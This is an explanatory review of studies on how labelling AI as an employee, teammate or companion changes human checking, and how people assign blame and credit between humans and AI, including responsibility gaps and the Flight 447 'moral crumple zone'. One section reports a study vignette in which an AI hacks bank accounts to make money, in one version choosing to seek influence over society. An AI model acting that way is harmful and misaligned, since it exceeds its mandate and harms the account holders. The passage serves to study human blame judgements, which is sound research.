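Including a group who read about a human Alex helps test whether people simply check any employee's work less carefully than a tool's. On average, managers did not. They scored almost exactly the same with Alex's drafts as with the tool's, and were about as likely to request a review. They assigned their team about 12 more points of accountability, but the team presumably included Alex.

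Among managers with AI on the chart, the estimates for Alex were in the opposite direction. F1 was about 5 points higher than with the tool, and requests for review were about 14 points lower. These estimates are also based on about 60 people per group. They suggest that the word "employee" alone is not enough to weaken checking, and that something about the employee being an *AI* matters.

Wiles and colleagues also formally compare ALEX-3 with Alex, but this adds no separate evidence. They reran the same statistical model with the human employee as the baseline instead of the tool. The model assumes that the difference between a human's drafts and a tool's is the same at all companies, so the estimates of how much the chart mattered are identical in both versions.

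In the March 2026 draft, the average difference in F1 between the human's work and the tool's was a tenth of a point on the 100-point scale. Some accounts claim more than the data support. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research group, Krass writes that managers took the most care with work they thought a human had done, and HCAMag makes a similar claim.

### "18% fewer errors"

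Wiles and colleagues marked the March draft as preliminary. According to HCAMag, they published a version in July with the subtitle "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight". HCAMag reports the same 16 per cent fall among managers with AI on the chart and says the label barely affected most managers. Krass also reports the subgroup result and no overall effect.

Two other summaries, both from BCG, omit the finding that the label made no clear difference overall. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by members of the team, describes a study of more than 1,200 managers who found 18 per cent fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the figure.

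The 18 per cent figure probably comes from the subgroup, where recall fell by 7.1 points from about 37 per cent, a drop of roughly 19 per cent. In the full sample, recall fell by 0.3 points from 41 per cent, a drop of less than 1 per cent. A reader who sees "18 per cent" next to "more than 1,200 managers" would reasonably think the drop applied to all of them, but it describes about 55 managers with ALEX-3 compared with about as many with the tool.

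*The New Excuse*, by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, applies the 16 and 44 per cent figures to managers in general. It also reports that 23 per cent of firms call their agents employees, but that figure is the share of surveyed managers with AI on the organisation chart, and some of them may work for the same firm.

In a summary of their own research, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that a randomised experiment found humanising AI can erode professional identity and trust, but in the March draft those findings are correlations from the survey. Managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee tended to report less trust in how their company would use it, but the companies may have differed in many other ways. In the experiment, reading about ALEX-3 did not make managers more worried about their jobs or less interested in adopting AI.

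### Calling AI a teammate or thought partner

Calling an AI a "teammate" might encourage more loafing than calling it an "employee", because a teammate is closer to an equal, while an employee works under a manager. *Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes two studies designed to test this, each with 400 people. In one, participants screen companies for venture capital investment with an AI presented as either a tool or a teammate. The study also examines whether the label works by making the AI seem to act on its own, and whether the label matters more when judgements are subjective.

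The other study uses the same labels for content moderation (deciding which posts a website should remove) and gives participants either low or high accountability for their decisions. This would show whether accountability prevents any loafing that the label causes. According to the study's full title, the teammate framing induces social loafing, but the published description gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

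*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable comparison. Microsoft researchers ran a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, who all had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. One group learned about Copilot's features and how to write basic prompts. The other learned to treat AI as a "thought partner" and a "smart intern" instead of a search engine, and practised refining its answers over several turns. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about AI at Gap, such as privacy and job losses.

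The best documents from the "thought partner" group were better than the best from the other group. The training may have encouraged people to put more effort into the exchange rather than loaf. But it taught them to go back and forth with the AI as well as to think of it as a partner, so employees who practised the same back-and-forth with a "tool" might have done equally well.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The standard training took place in the morning and the "thought partner" training in the afternoon, so the time of day might explain part of the difference. The analysis of these documents covers only 210 of the 388 people, and the two groups dropped out at different rates. A language model graded the documents, and its grades were sensitive to length. None of the grades measured whether people had checked Copilot's output, so the experiment cannot show whether thinking of AI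 as a partner makes people miss more errors.

### Machines, tools and companions

People also pick up ideas about AI from news stories and advertising. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines by explaining how they generate text. Another presented them as tools by describing the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as social companions with their own intentions. All three videos had the same introduction, conclusion and narrator.

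In the first experiment, 470 people watched one of the videos or none, then rated how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. People who saw the companion video rated them 2.76 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They did not trust the models' answers more, and trust was highest among people who saw the tool video.

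In the second experiment, 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions after reading responses from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the responses were correct. Half also contradicted themselves, for example by stating that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving is completely banned there. Chen and colleagues counted a participant as relying on Theta when their answer matched Theta's.

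They call the effects on reliance "nuanced". The main effect was that people who saw the machine video were less likely to follow self-contradictory responses. The video may have made them more alert to bad reasoning by reminding them how the text is produced.

This wariness would not have made their answers more accurate in the experiment. The researchers gave Theta equal numbers of correct and incorrect contradictory responses, so a contradiction did not indicate whether the answer was right. Outside the laboratory, contradictions are probably more common in wrong answers, so noticing one would be a reason to look further. The experiment shows increased vigilance, but it was not designed to show that vigilance improves accuracy.

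### Telling people what an AI values

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) told people about an AI's views instead of giving it a role. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts on subjects such as a favourite food or holiday, while an AI suggested words. Some participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values on social questions, trust, security and religion. The researchers made the chart by asking OpenAI's GPT-4o 15 questions from an international survey of values, at least ten times each.

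Seeing the AI's values reduced the share of the final text that came from the AI by an average of 20 per cent. Participants in both countries relied on the AI less, although the Indian participants relied on it more to begin with. Participants also wrote more distinctive texts when the chart showed only the AI's values, but not when it showed their own values alongside. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a direct comparison to reduce reliance on the AI the most.

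Participants may have reacted more to the idea that the AI had a point of view than to the suggestions themselves, since Gao and colleagues found that most suggestions were neutral with respect to the values in the chart. Someone who writes more of an essay about a festival themselves because the AI has views on religion has become more independent, but not necessarily better at spotting a biased suggestion. The task had no right answers, so using less of the AI's text did not make an essay more or less accurate.

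### Which descriptions changed behaviour

The managers, trivia players and essay writers did such different tasks that the sizes of the effects can't be compared, but their direction still matters to anyone choosing how to describe an AI. Only the experiment with managers measured how well people found errors. Calling the AI an employee made no clear difference to managers overall, but it may have made those whose companies already had AI on the organizational chart worse at checking. Companies with such a chart have the most reason to take that possibility seriously.

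The two descriptions that made people rely less on AI each gave them something to be wary of. One explained how a language model produces its text, and the other described what it supposedly values. The people who changed their behaviour were ordinary internet users, most of whom had no professional duty to check the answers. Nobody has yet given the managers in the ALEX-3 experiment a similar explanation, so it is unknown whether one would help someone who has 20 minutes to review five budgets.

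## How people divide blame and credit between a person and an AI

A manager who has 20 minutes to review five budgets will let some errors through. When an error does harm, the manager, colleagues and customers all judge who is to blame. Right or wrong, their judgements can influence whom a company disciplines and whether an employee admits a mistake.

### What people judge by

Attribution theories describe how people explain one another's behaviour. The psychologist Fritz Heider, a founder of this research, distinguished causes inside a person, such as character and beliefs, from causes outside, such as pressure from others. People judge a harmful act more harshly when they think its cause was inside the person. On this theory, people would blame a loan officer less for a wrongful refusal if the software recommended it, and more if the software recommended approval and she refused anyway.

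The psychologist Mark Alicke argued that blame depends on how much control people think someone had. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, apply his model to AI. The model has three parts: whether someone chose the action, how much the action contributed to the outcome, and whether the person wanted or foresaw that outcome. A loan officer who signs a refusal scores high on all three. The AI contributes a lot to the refusal, but it runs under rules the bank set, and it would be odd to say it wanted the applicant to be refused.

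In research on chains of events, people tended to pick the event nearest the outcome as its cause, and to pick an act that broke a rule over one that didn't. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people single out free, deliberate human acts as causes over natural events. How people divide blame and credit should also depend on whether they think the AI has a mind, because something without thoughts can't intend or foresee anything.

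### A driver, a warning and a crash

These theories make two rival predictions about AI. If people see it as a tool, they should assign it no responsibility. They would hold a driver with an AI assistant as responsible for a crash as a driver without one, or more responsible because she had better information. If people see the AI as an agent that could have acted differently, they should assign it some of the responsibility and the driver less.

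Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, tested these predictions with 746 people, who read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant. The assistant was either inactive or active, and when active it spoke to the driver or made the steering wheel vibrate. In some versions the car crashed, and in others the driver avoided the crash. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver was responsible and that the AI was responsible, each on a separate scale from −100 to +100, so the two ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

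| | Crash | Crash avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Change in driver's rating when the AI was active | −28 | −43 |
| Change in AI's rating when it was active | +47 | +137 |
| Active AI's rating compared with driver's | −68 | +14 (not significant) |

An active AI took some responsibility, and it made no difference whether it spoke or vibrated. A humanlike voice was therefore not the reason.

Another 194 people read the crash story with a warning system that had no AI. This system's rating did not rise when it was active and, if anything, fell by about 14 points. This is good evidence that people treat an AI differently from an instrument that does the same job.

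The evidence that an AI lowers the driver's rating more than a plain instrument does is weaker. The rating still fell by 17 points when the plain instrument was active. That drop was not significant in the study's main model, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the simple difference runs from about 6 to 29 points. This overlaps with the interval for the AI, which runs from about 17 to 38.

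Oddly, participants also agreed strongly that the AI was a tool. Some may have called it responsible only as a cause, the way ice on the road is responsible for a crash, but the plain system gave the driver similar information and so should have counted as a cause to a similar degree. Longin and colleagues think people may attribute some kind of intention to an AI even when it has no face or body. People may also see no conflict between calling an AI a tool and calling it responsible, just as they can see the same AI as both a tool and a teammate.

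### Beside an AI or beside a colleague

The imagined bank whose lending team rejected qualified applicants comes from Nyilasy and colleagues, who ran four experiments on such cases with 1,801 people. Participants read that a person had processed loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague, and that an audit had found the team responsible for a mistake. The story gave no sign of which of the two had made it. Participants then used sliders to divide 100 points of responsibility between the two team members. Some imagined being the person in the story, and others judged someone else.

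| Experiment and mistake | Who was judged | Person's share with an AI | Person's share with a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | +7.0 |
| 2: falsified financial information | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | +13.2 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | +11.1 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | +10.4 |
| 4: discrimination | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | +9.0 |
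| 4: discrimination | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | +10.3 |

(The paper's overview gives 14.2 for the second difference, but 13.2 fits its detailed results.)

On average, the person got about 10 points more when their partner was an AI. The effect was much the same for a serious offence as for a filing error that made another team work overtime. It also held when people judged themselves, even though they had a motive to blame the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants gave themselves 8 to 10 points less than they gave "Jo", an employee in the same position, but working with an AI increased both shares by about the same amount.

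Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect partly to perceived autonomy, or how free each party seemed to be to act independently. In the second experiment, the person's autonomy score was about 17.6 points higher, relative to their partner's, when the partner was an AI. Each extra point of autonomy went with about 0.3 points more responsibility. Multiplying these figures gives about 5.3 points, or 44 per cent of the total 12.2-point effect, so more than half has some other explanation.

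The calculation also assumes that beliefs about autonomy affect judgements of responsibility, not the reverse. Participants rated autonomy after dividing responsibility, and those who had just held the person responsible may have rated that person as freer so that their answers would be consistent. An experiment that varied the AI's autonomy directly would give better evidence.

The results did not support two other explanations. Participants saw less of a mind in the AI than in a colleague, but how much mind they saw in their partner did not predict how they divided responsibility. The second explanation was that people took more responsibility because the AI threatened their sense of worth, but those who felt more threatened took slightly less.

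All four experiments used imagined scenarios set in a bank, so it is unknown whether people would accept a real reprimand under the same conditions. None of the experiments was preregistered, meaning the researchers did not publicly commit to their analysis beforehand. The lack of preregistration matters most for the first experiment, where the result only just reached significance. The later effects are larger and consistent with one another, so they are unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of analysis.

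It is also debatable whether the extra responsibility is a mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that an even split was the rational answer, because the story gave no reason to blame either party. But participants know that bank employees can usually question or override software, which may be a good reason to expect more of the employee.

A person who works with an AI may have little real influence on the outcome. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer, 2019) compared a mathematical model of causal responsibility with what people did when a classification system helped them. The study implies that when a system is far more capable than its user, the user contributes little to the outcome, even if their formal role is a major one. For example, if a loan officer departs from an AI's recommendation on three files in 100, anyone who knows the recommendations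 can predict 97 of her decisions. People who assume that she was the main influence on those decisions will blame her for more than she controlled.

### One ordering that fits both results

These findings are compatible if, for the same contribution, people blame an instrument least, an AI more and a person most. The first experiment compared an active AI with an inactive one and with a plain instrument, and people held the driver less responsible when the AI was active. In the second, people held the lender more responsible when working with an AI than with a human colleague.

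Suppose people rate each party's blame separately and always give a loan officer 60. They give her partner 0 if it is a spreadsheet, 40 if it is an AI and 60 if it is a colleague. The table converts these ratings into shares of 100 points.

| Partner | Officer's rating | Partner's rating | Officer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| AI | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Colleague | 60 | 60 | 50 |

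In this example, people blame the officer the same amount throughout, and only her partner's blame changes. Yet a researcher who compared the first two rows would conclude that an AI reduces the officer's blame, while one who compared the last two would conclude that an AI increases it by 10 points. The slider in the lending experiments can't distinguish a change in the partner's blame from a real increase in blame for the person.

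An experiment would contradict this ordering if people blamed an AI no more than an instrument, or at least as much as a person, for the same act. Finding that people blame an AI more than the person working with it would not be enough, because the two usually do different things. Neither research team tested all three kinds of partner. The driving study had no human passenger giving the warning, and the lending studies had no spreadsheet.

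### The same act by a person and by an AI

Carro and Lagnado came closer to testing the upper half of the ordering directly by swapping the roles of the human and the AI. In their basic story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking into bank accounts. In another version, the user orders the hacking. The researchers also reversed both stories, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

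| What the party did | Blame if a human did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts as ordered | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack, and did it | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more in every row, which supports the ordering. In the basic story, they blamed the AI (74) more than its user (50), but the AI had picked the criminal method, and a human who picked the same method was blamed more (94).

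The largest gap is in the second row, where one party follows an order. People may assume that an AI, unlike a person, has to obey. The gap was half as large when the hacker chose the method, which fits the idea that autonomy affects blame. But more autonomy did not always bring more blame: the AI's blame stayed at 73 in a third version, where it also set its own goal, deciding that money would increase its influence on society.

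The comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited participants for the reversed stories separately instead of randomly assigning people to a version, and those participants were about seven years older on average. An AI ordering a person to rob a bank is also a strange scenario, and people may have blamed the human partly for obeying it. Still, a modest age difference would not easily explain gaps of 20 to 40 points.

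How much participants blamed the user also depended on who else was in the story. When the researchers added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants held the user less responsible but judged the AI much as before. In another version, the researchers described the AI as a language model that planned the theft and a separate program that carried it out. Blame on a user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28 for the same actions. At the bank, a report that names the vendor, the model and the workflow software separately might make the loan officer look less guilty than one that mentions only "the AI".

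### Advisers, human and artificial

People judge an AI more like a person when it only gives advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested this with real choices and money. First, 60 people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 points while giving 40 to a climate charity. Some had read advice from a person or GPT-4 recommending one of the options. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent. They also divided 100 points of responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser.

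The table shows their judgements of people who chose selfishly.

| Advice before the selfish choice | Points spent on punishment: AI adviser | Points spent on punishment: human adviser | AI adviser's share of responsibility | Human adviser's share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be selfish" | 4.33 | 4.35 | 35.7 | 37.8 |
| "Be generous" | 6.03 | 6.21 | 16.6 | 15.9 |

People who had received no advice were given 5.41 points of punishment. As attribution theory predicts, people who chose selfishly were punished somewhat less if they had been advised to be selfish, and more if they had ignored generous advice. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference to punishment.

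When the decision-maker followed selfish advice, people assigned about two points more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI. The direction fits the ordering, but the difference is small, and the researchers treat this part of the analysis as exploratory. They also discuss why people who saw a difference in responsibility did not punish accordingly. A rough calculation suggests that the experiment may have been unable to detect a difference in punishment. People assigned advisers about 20 points more responsibility when their selfish advice was followed than when their generous advice was ignored, and punishment was about 1.8 points lower. At that rate, a two-point difference in responsibility would change punishment by less than 0.2 points, which is within the experiment's margin of error.

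The study's design may also have made the AI and human advisers seem alike. The judges never read the advice, and they were told that both advisers had received the same instructions. Each judge saw every combination, so anyone who wanted to be consistent could treat the two equally.

An older study counts more clearly against a strict ordering. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked people about decisions on whether to release defendants on bail. Participants attributed similar levels of causal responsibility, blame and liability to an AI and a human in the same role, whether adviser or decision-maker. The gap between an AI and a person may depend on how much freedom people think the job allows. That would explain the small gap between advisers, who have no power to decide, but not the similar ratings for decision-makers.

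### Where machines take more blame

Driverless cars are a bigger problem for the ordering. *Road rage against the machine*, a paper on whether language models share human biases, reports that recent research suggests people tend to blame intelligent autonomous machines more than humans for identical harm. Such a result would contradict the ordering.

The ordering may hold only when a person and an AI share a task. A lending team has an employee who could have objected, whereas a self-driving car has no driver to blame. In a 2020 study of shared-control cars, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed drivers more than their automated cars when both made mistakes. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people reason differently about teams because they ask which member had the discretion to act.

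But this restriction is a guess made after the fact, and research on machines acting alone is not consistent either. In one study that Carro and Lagnado review, people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision. In another, which used a moral dilemma, people blamed robots more than humans for not choosing the option that would do the most good. People may expect a machine to calculate the best outcome and blame it when it doesn't, which has little to do with how free it seems.

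In *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025) asked 321 people about the outcomes of decisions shared by a human and an AI. Overall, participants gave more responsibility to the AI. This shows that the person does not always get the larger share, but it would contradict the ordering only if a human in the AI's position had received no more responsibility than the AI did.

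*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) found that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. This seems to conflict with the finding that lenders blamed themselves more when they worked with an AI, but the fourth lending experiment showed a milder version of the same bias. Participants gave the AI a share of 44 points when they judged themselves and 36 when they judged Jo. They gave a human colleague 55 and 45, so they used a colleague as an excuse at least as much as they used the AI.

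### Names, minds and grammar

Describing an AI as more humanlike might lead people to blame it more nearly as they would a person. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested this with stories based on real incidents, such as a hospital algorithm that put senior staff ahead of front-line doctors for Covid vaccines. In one experiment, some participants read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. They rated its fault at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 2.4 among people who read about a nameless program.

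In another experiment, 101 people divided 100 points of responsibility among five parties after an AI had shown violent videos to a small child. Describing the AI as having awareness and intentions, along with human details such as the name Tony and a guitar, raised its share from 5.8 to 10.2 points and lowered the company's from 29.5 to 23.2. Joo sees a possible risk that companies will use AI as a scapegoat.

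The evidence for scapegoating is weak. Both changes only just reached statistical significance, and only because the analysis used one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. When participants in the earlier experiment rated each party separately, they blamed the company no less. In the story about the videos, participants gave even an AI with a name and a hobby a smaller share of the blame than any human party.

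Joo's result is consistent with the finding that mind perception did not explain the extra responsibility assigned to lenders. Joo compared two descriptions of an AI, while the lending experiments compared an AI with a colleague. A humanlike description can lead people to blame an AI more, even if something else, such as its lack of freedom, explains why they blame it less than a colleague.

The kind of machine may also affect how people assign blame. In Kawai, Miyake and colleagues' *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), people failed at a game with a human, robot or computer partner. How much of a mind they saw in a human or robot partner was related to how they attributed the failure, but the researchers found no such relationship for a computer partner.

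Grammar has a less certain effect on blame. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous cold remedy put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. was the grammatical agent and "made an error when it recommended" the remedy. In the other, the remedy "was generated by" Dr. A.I., and the company was the subject of more of the sentences.

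On average, students rated the AI's responsibility at 49.9 out of 100 in the first version and 49.1 in the second. The wording had a detectable effect only among students with little experience of AI, who held it more responsible when it was the grammatical agent. This is plausible, because people who don't know how a system works may rely more on how someone describes it. But few of these students had much experience (the median was 10 on a scale up to 100), and the result was only moderately significant.

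The paper also concludes that the agent wording made all participants hold the company less responsible. The averages don't support this, since the company's rating was higher with the agent wording (72.1) than without it (69.3). The claim comes from the "main effect" in a statistical model where the effect of the wording depends on experience, so it applies only to people at one particular level of experience.

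The students also disagreed sharply about how responsible the AI was. Sixteen of the 122 gave it no responsibility, and 11 gave it the maximum. An average near 50 may therefore combine the views of some people who see the AI as a mere tool and others who see it as fully responsible. If so, the ordering holds only on average, and a loan officer can't assume that her own manager shares the average view.

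The "AI employee" label seemed to shift accountability onto the AI mainly at companies that already had AI on their organisation charts.

### Who gets the credit

An AI also seems to get less credit than a person for the same work. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 office workers to imagine writing something at work with either an AI system or a human colleague. The workers decided how much authorship credit their partner deserved, depending on the kind and amount of help it gave and who took the initiative. They consistently gave the AI less credit than a colleague for equivalent help.

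Workers who leave an AI off the title page may still value its help as highly as a colleague's. They may withhold authorship because it usually implies that someone will take responsibility for the text. The journal *Nature* gives this as a reason for not accepting language models as authors.

Human advisers also get more credit than AI advisers, but the gap is smaller. Leib and colleagues found that when decision-makers followed advice to be generous, human advisers received 37.5 points of the responsibility and AI advisers received 35.0. The shares were almost the same for selfish advice, so advisers got about as much credit as blame.

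In the driving experiment, by contrast, an active AI's responsibility rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the car crashed, while the driver's rating barely changed. Longin and colleagues compare this with research in which people saw human advisers as more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones.

A simpler explanation may be that the AI did little to deserve blame. In both versions it gave a warning, and the driver determined whether that prevented a crash. So the AI arguably did its job even when the driver crashed. To compare credit with blame fairly, the researchers would need a version in which the AI gave bad advice. They also tested the plain warning system only in the crash story, so their results don't show whether people would give an ordinary warning light as much credit as the AI for helping to avoid a crash.

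Onlookers can credit an AI only if they know it took part. In research by Draxler and colleagues, which He and colleagues describe, people who wrote postcards with help were less likely to declare an AI's involvement than another person's, even though they did not consider themselves authors of the AI's text. The farming analysts who followed Claude Code's suggestions also seldom mentioned the tool. Yet in two studies by Draxler and colleagues, 43 and 62 per cent of participants thought disclosure should be mandatory.

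## Who answers for the decision in organisations and in law

Courts, regulators and employers can fine people, dismiss them or take away their licences, so they need better grounds than an onlooker's sense of who was to blame. According to one well-known argument, some machines cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) begins *The responsibility gap* with who is responsible for what ordinary objects do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. An operating manual divides responsibility in the same way. Users can control the machine because they know from the manual what it will do, and they accept responsibility for the results when they switch it on.

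Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings, so its maker cannot predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. The user cannot predict it either, because no manual can describe behaviour that the machine has yet to learn.
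4. A person often cannot supervise the machine, because it has information they lack or acts too fast.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. The system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall, but it could not have foreseen this wait. It also could not have removed every such error in advance, because the system learns by trial and error.

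Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so it must find a moral and legal way to deal with the gap. Society already deals with accidents that are nobody's fault by spreading the cost through taxes and insurance.

The second premise is weaker for lending software that stops learning before the vendor sells it. The bank can test a fixed program, and the vendor can answer for the version it sold. But Matthias points out that nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by reading the numbers inside it. People have to infer it from tests, which may not include anyone like the self-employed applicant.

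### Three replies

One reply is that people don't need to predict a particular error to be responsible for it. A bank that knows its software is wrong on one application in ten can foresee that the software will refuse some good applicants, even if it can't tell which. The bank still chose to buy the software and decided how much time officers would have to check it. Matthias accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. That defence is reasonable for a cancer-detecting machine in a region without pathologists, but much less convincing for a bank that already employs loan officers.

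Others argue that too many people are responsible, not too few. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands". Her example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had helped develop it that it was hard to tell who was responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems become more complex. But people may still be responsible even when they are hard to identify.

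Suppose the vendor trained the lending software on too few self-employed applicants, the bank never tested it on them, and the officer's manager gave her ninety seconds a file. All three contributed to the refusal and could have acted differently, even though each can say that their own failing would have done no harm without the others.

This reply does not cover cases where everyone took reasonable care and the software still made a mistake. Nobody deserves blame in such cases, but that is also true of many accidents that involve no AI. Someone may still have to explain the refusal or compensate the applicant, just as an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrongdoing. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is.

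The third reply is to have an expert check the machine's output and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this in a footnote because the cancer-detecting machine is meant for places that have no expert. If every machine could have an expert to control it, he writes, nobody would need the machine. Many organisations have an expert check the output anyway. Radiologists read every scan in the Swedish screening trial, and the loan officer signs every refusal. There is then always someone to hold responsible, but that person may have little control.

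### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

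One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also stopped overriding actions that could cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it, and the plane stalled.

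The design of the cockpit made the mistake harder to correct. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, so for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The nose then rose so far that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

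French investigators blamed a combination of factors, including the sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's training and response. Elish found that American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but one report mentioned this only in its second half.

Aviation rules also focus on the pilot. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does so in an emergency and the plane crashes, it has still met the standard, so officially only the pilot can have failed.

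How little control the pilots had is debatable. They could move the plane as they wished, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses, so they had little practice at the manual flying they suddenly had to do.

French courts have since disagreed about the same crash. In 2023 a court cleared Airbus and Air France, finding some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, as saying the lower court had overlooked the "causal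 chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". Both companies said they would appeal.

The judge's reasoning is close to Elish's, but the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", whereas Elish describes control as shared between people and machines. The case also shows that official blame can move away from the operator, although this took almost 17 years.

### When operators take the blame and when they escape it

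Nissenbaum also worried about the opposite problem, in which people excuse their own failings by "blaming the computer". She listed this among the obstacles to accountability. The managers who gave an "AI employee" part of the accountability for its drafts may have been doing something similar.

Elish compares Flight 447 with the Therac-25 and the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The comparison suggests when an operator is likely to take the blame.

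| | Flight 447 | Three Mile Island | Therac-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the operators tell that something was wrong? | Yes, but the signals were confusing | Yes, but they lacked key information | Only from patients who reported pain |
| Did the automation work as designed? | Yes, after the sensors failed | Yes, but the design was poor | No, the software had an error |
| When did the public hear of it? | At once | At once | Nearly two years after the first overdose |
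| Whom or what did early news reports blame? | The pilots | The operators | The computer |

Elish suggests that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated properly. This fits a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators described failures in Uber's software. But the reports Elish quotes about the Flight 447 pilots appeared in 2012, after a full investigation, so timing cannot be the whole explanation.

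The first two rows of the table may matter more. An operator seems most likely to take the blame when they could in principle have prevented the harm and the machine met its specification. At the bank, that operator would be an officer who signed a refusal after the software performed at its advertised accuracy. She could more easily avoid blame if the software had a proven fault that her screen did not show.

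It is sometimes fair for people who use a faulty system to escape blame. The Therac-25's technicians could not have known that the machine had already delivered a dose, because it displayed an error instead. An officer who never opened the applicant's tax returns does not have that excuse, even if the software was also faulty.

Both kinds of misplaced blame can occur in the same case. The officer may tell friends that the computer refused the loan, while the bank's report names her as the person who approved the refusal. The vendor and the bank both have an interest in what that report contains, and she may have no say in it.

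### Who owns the outcome inside a company

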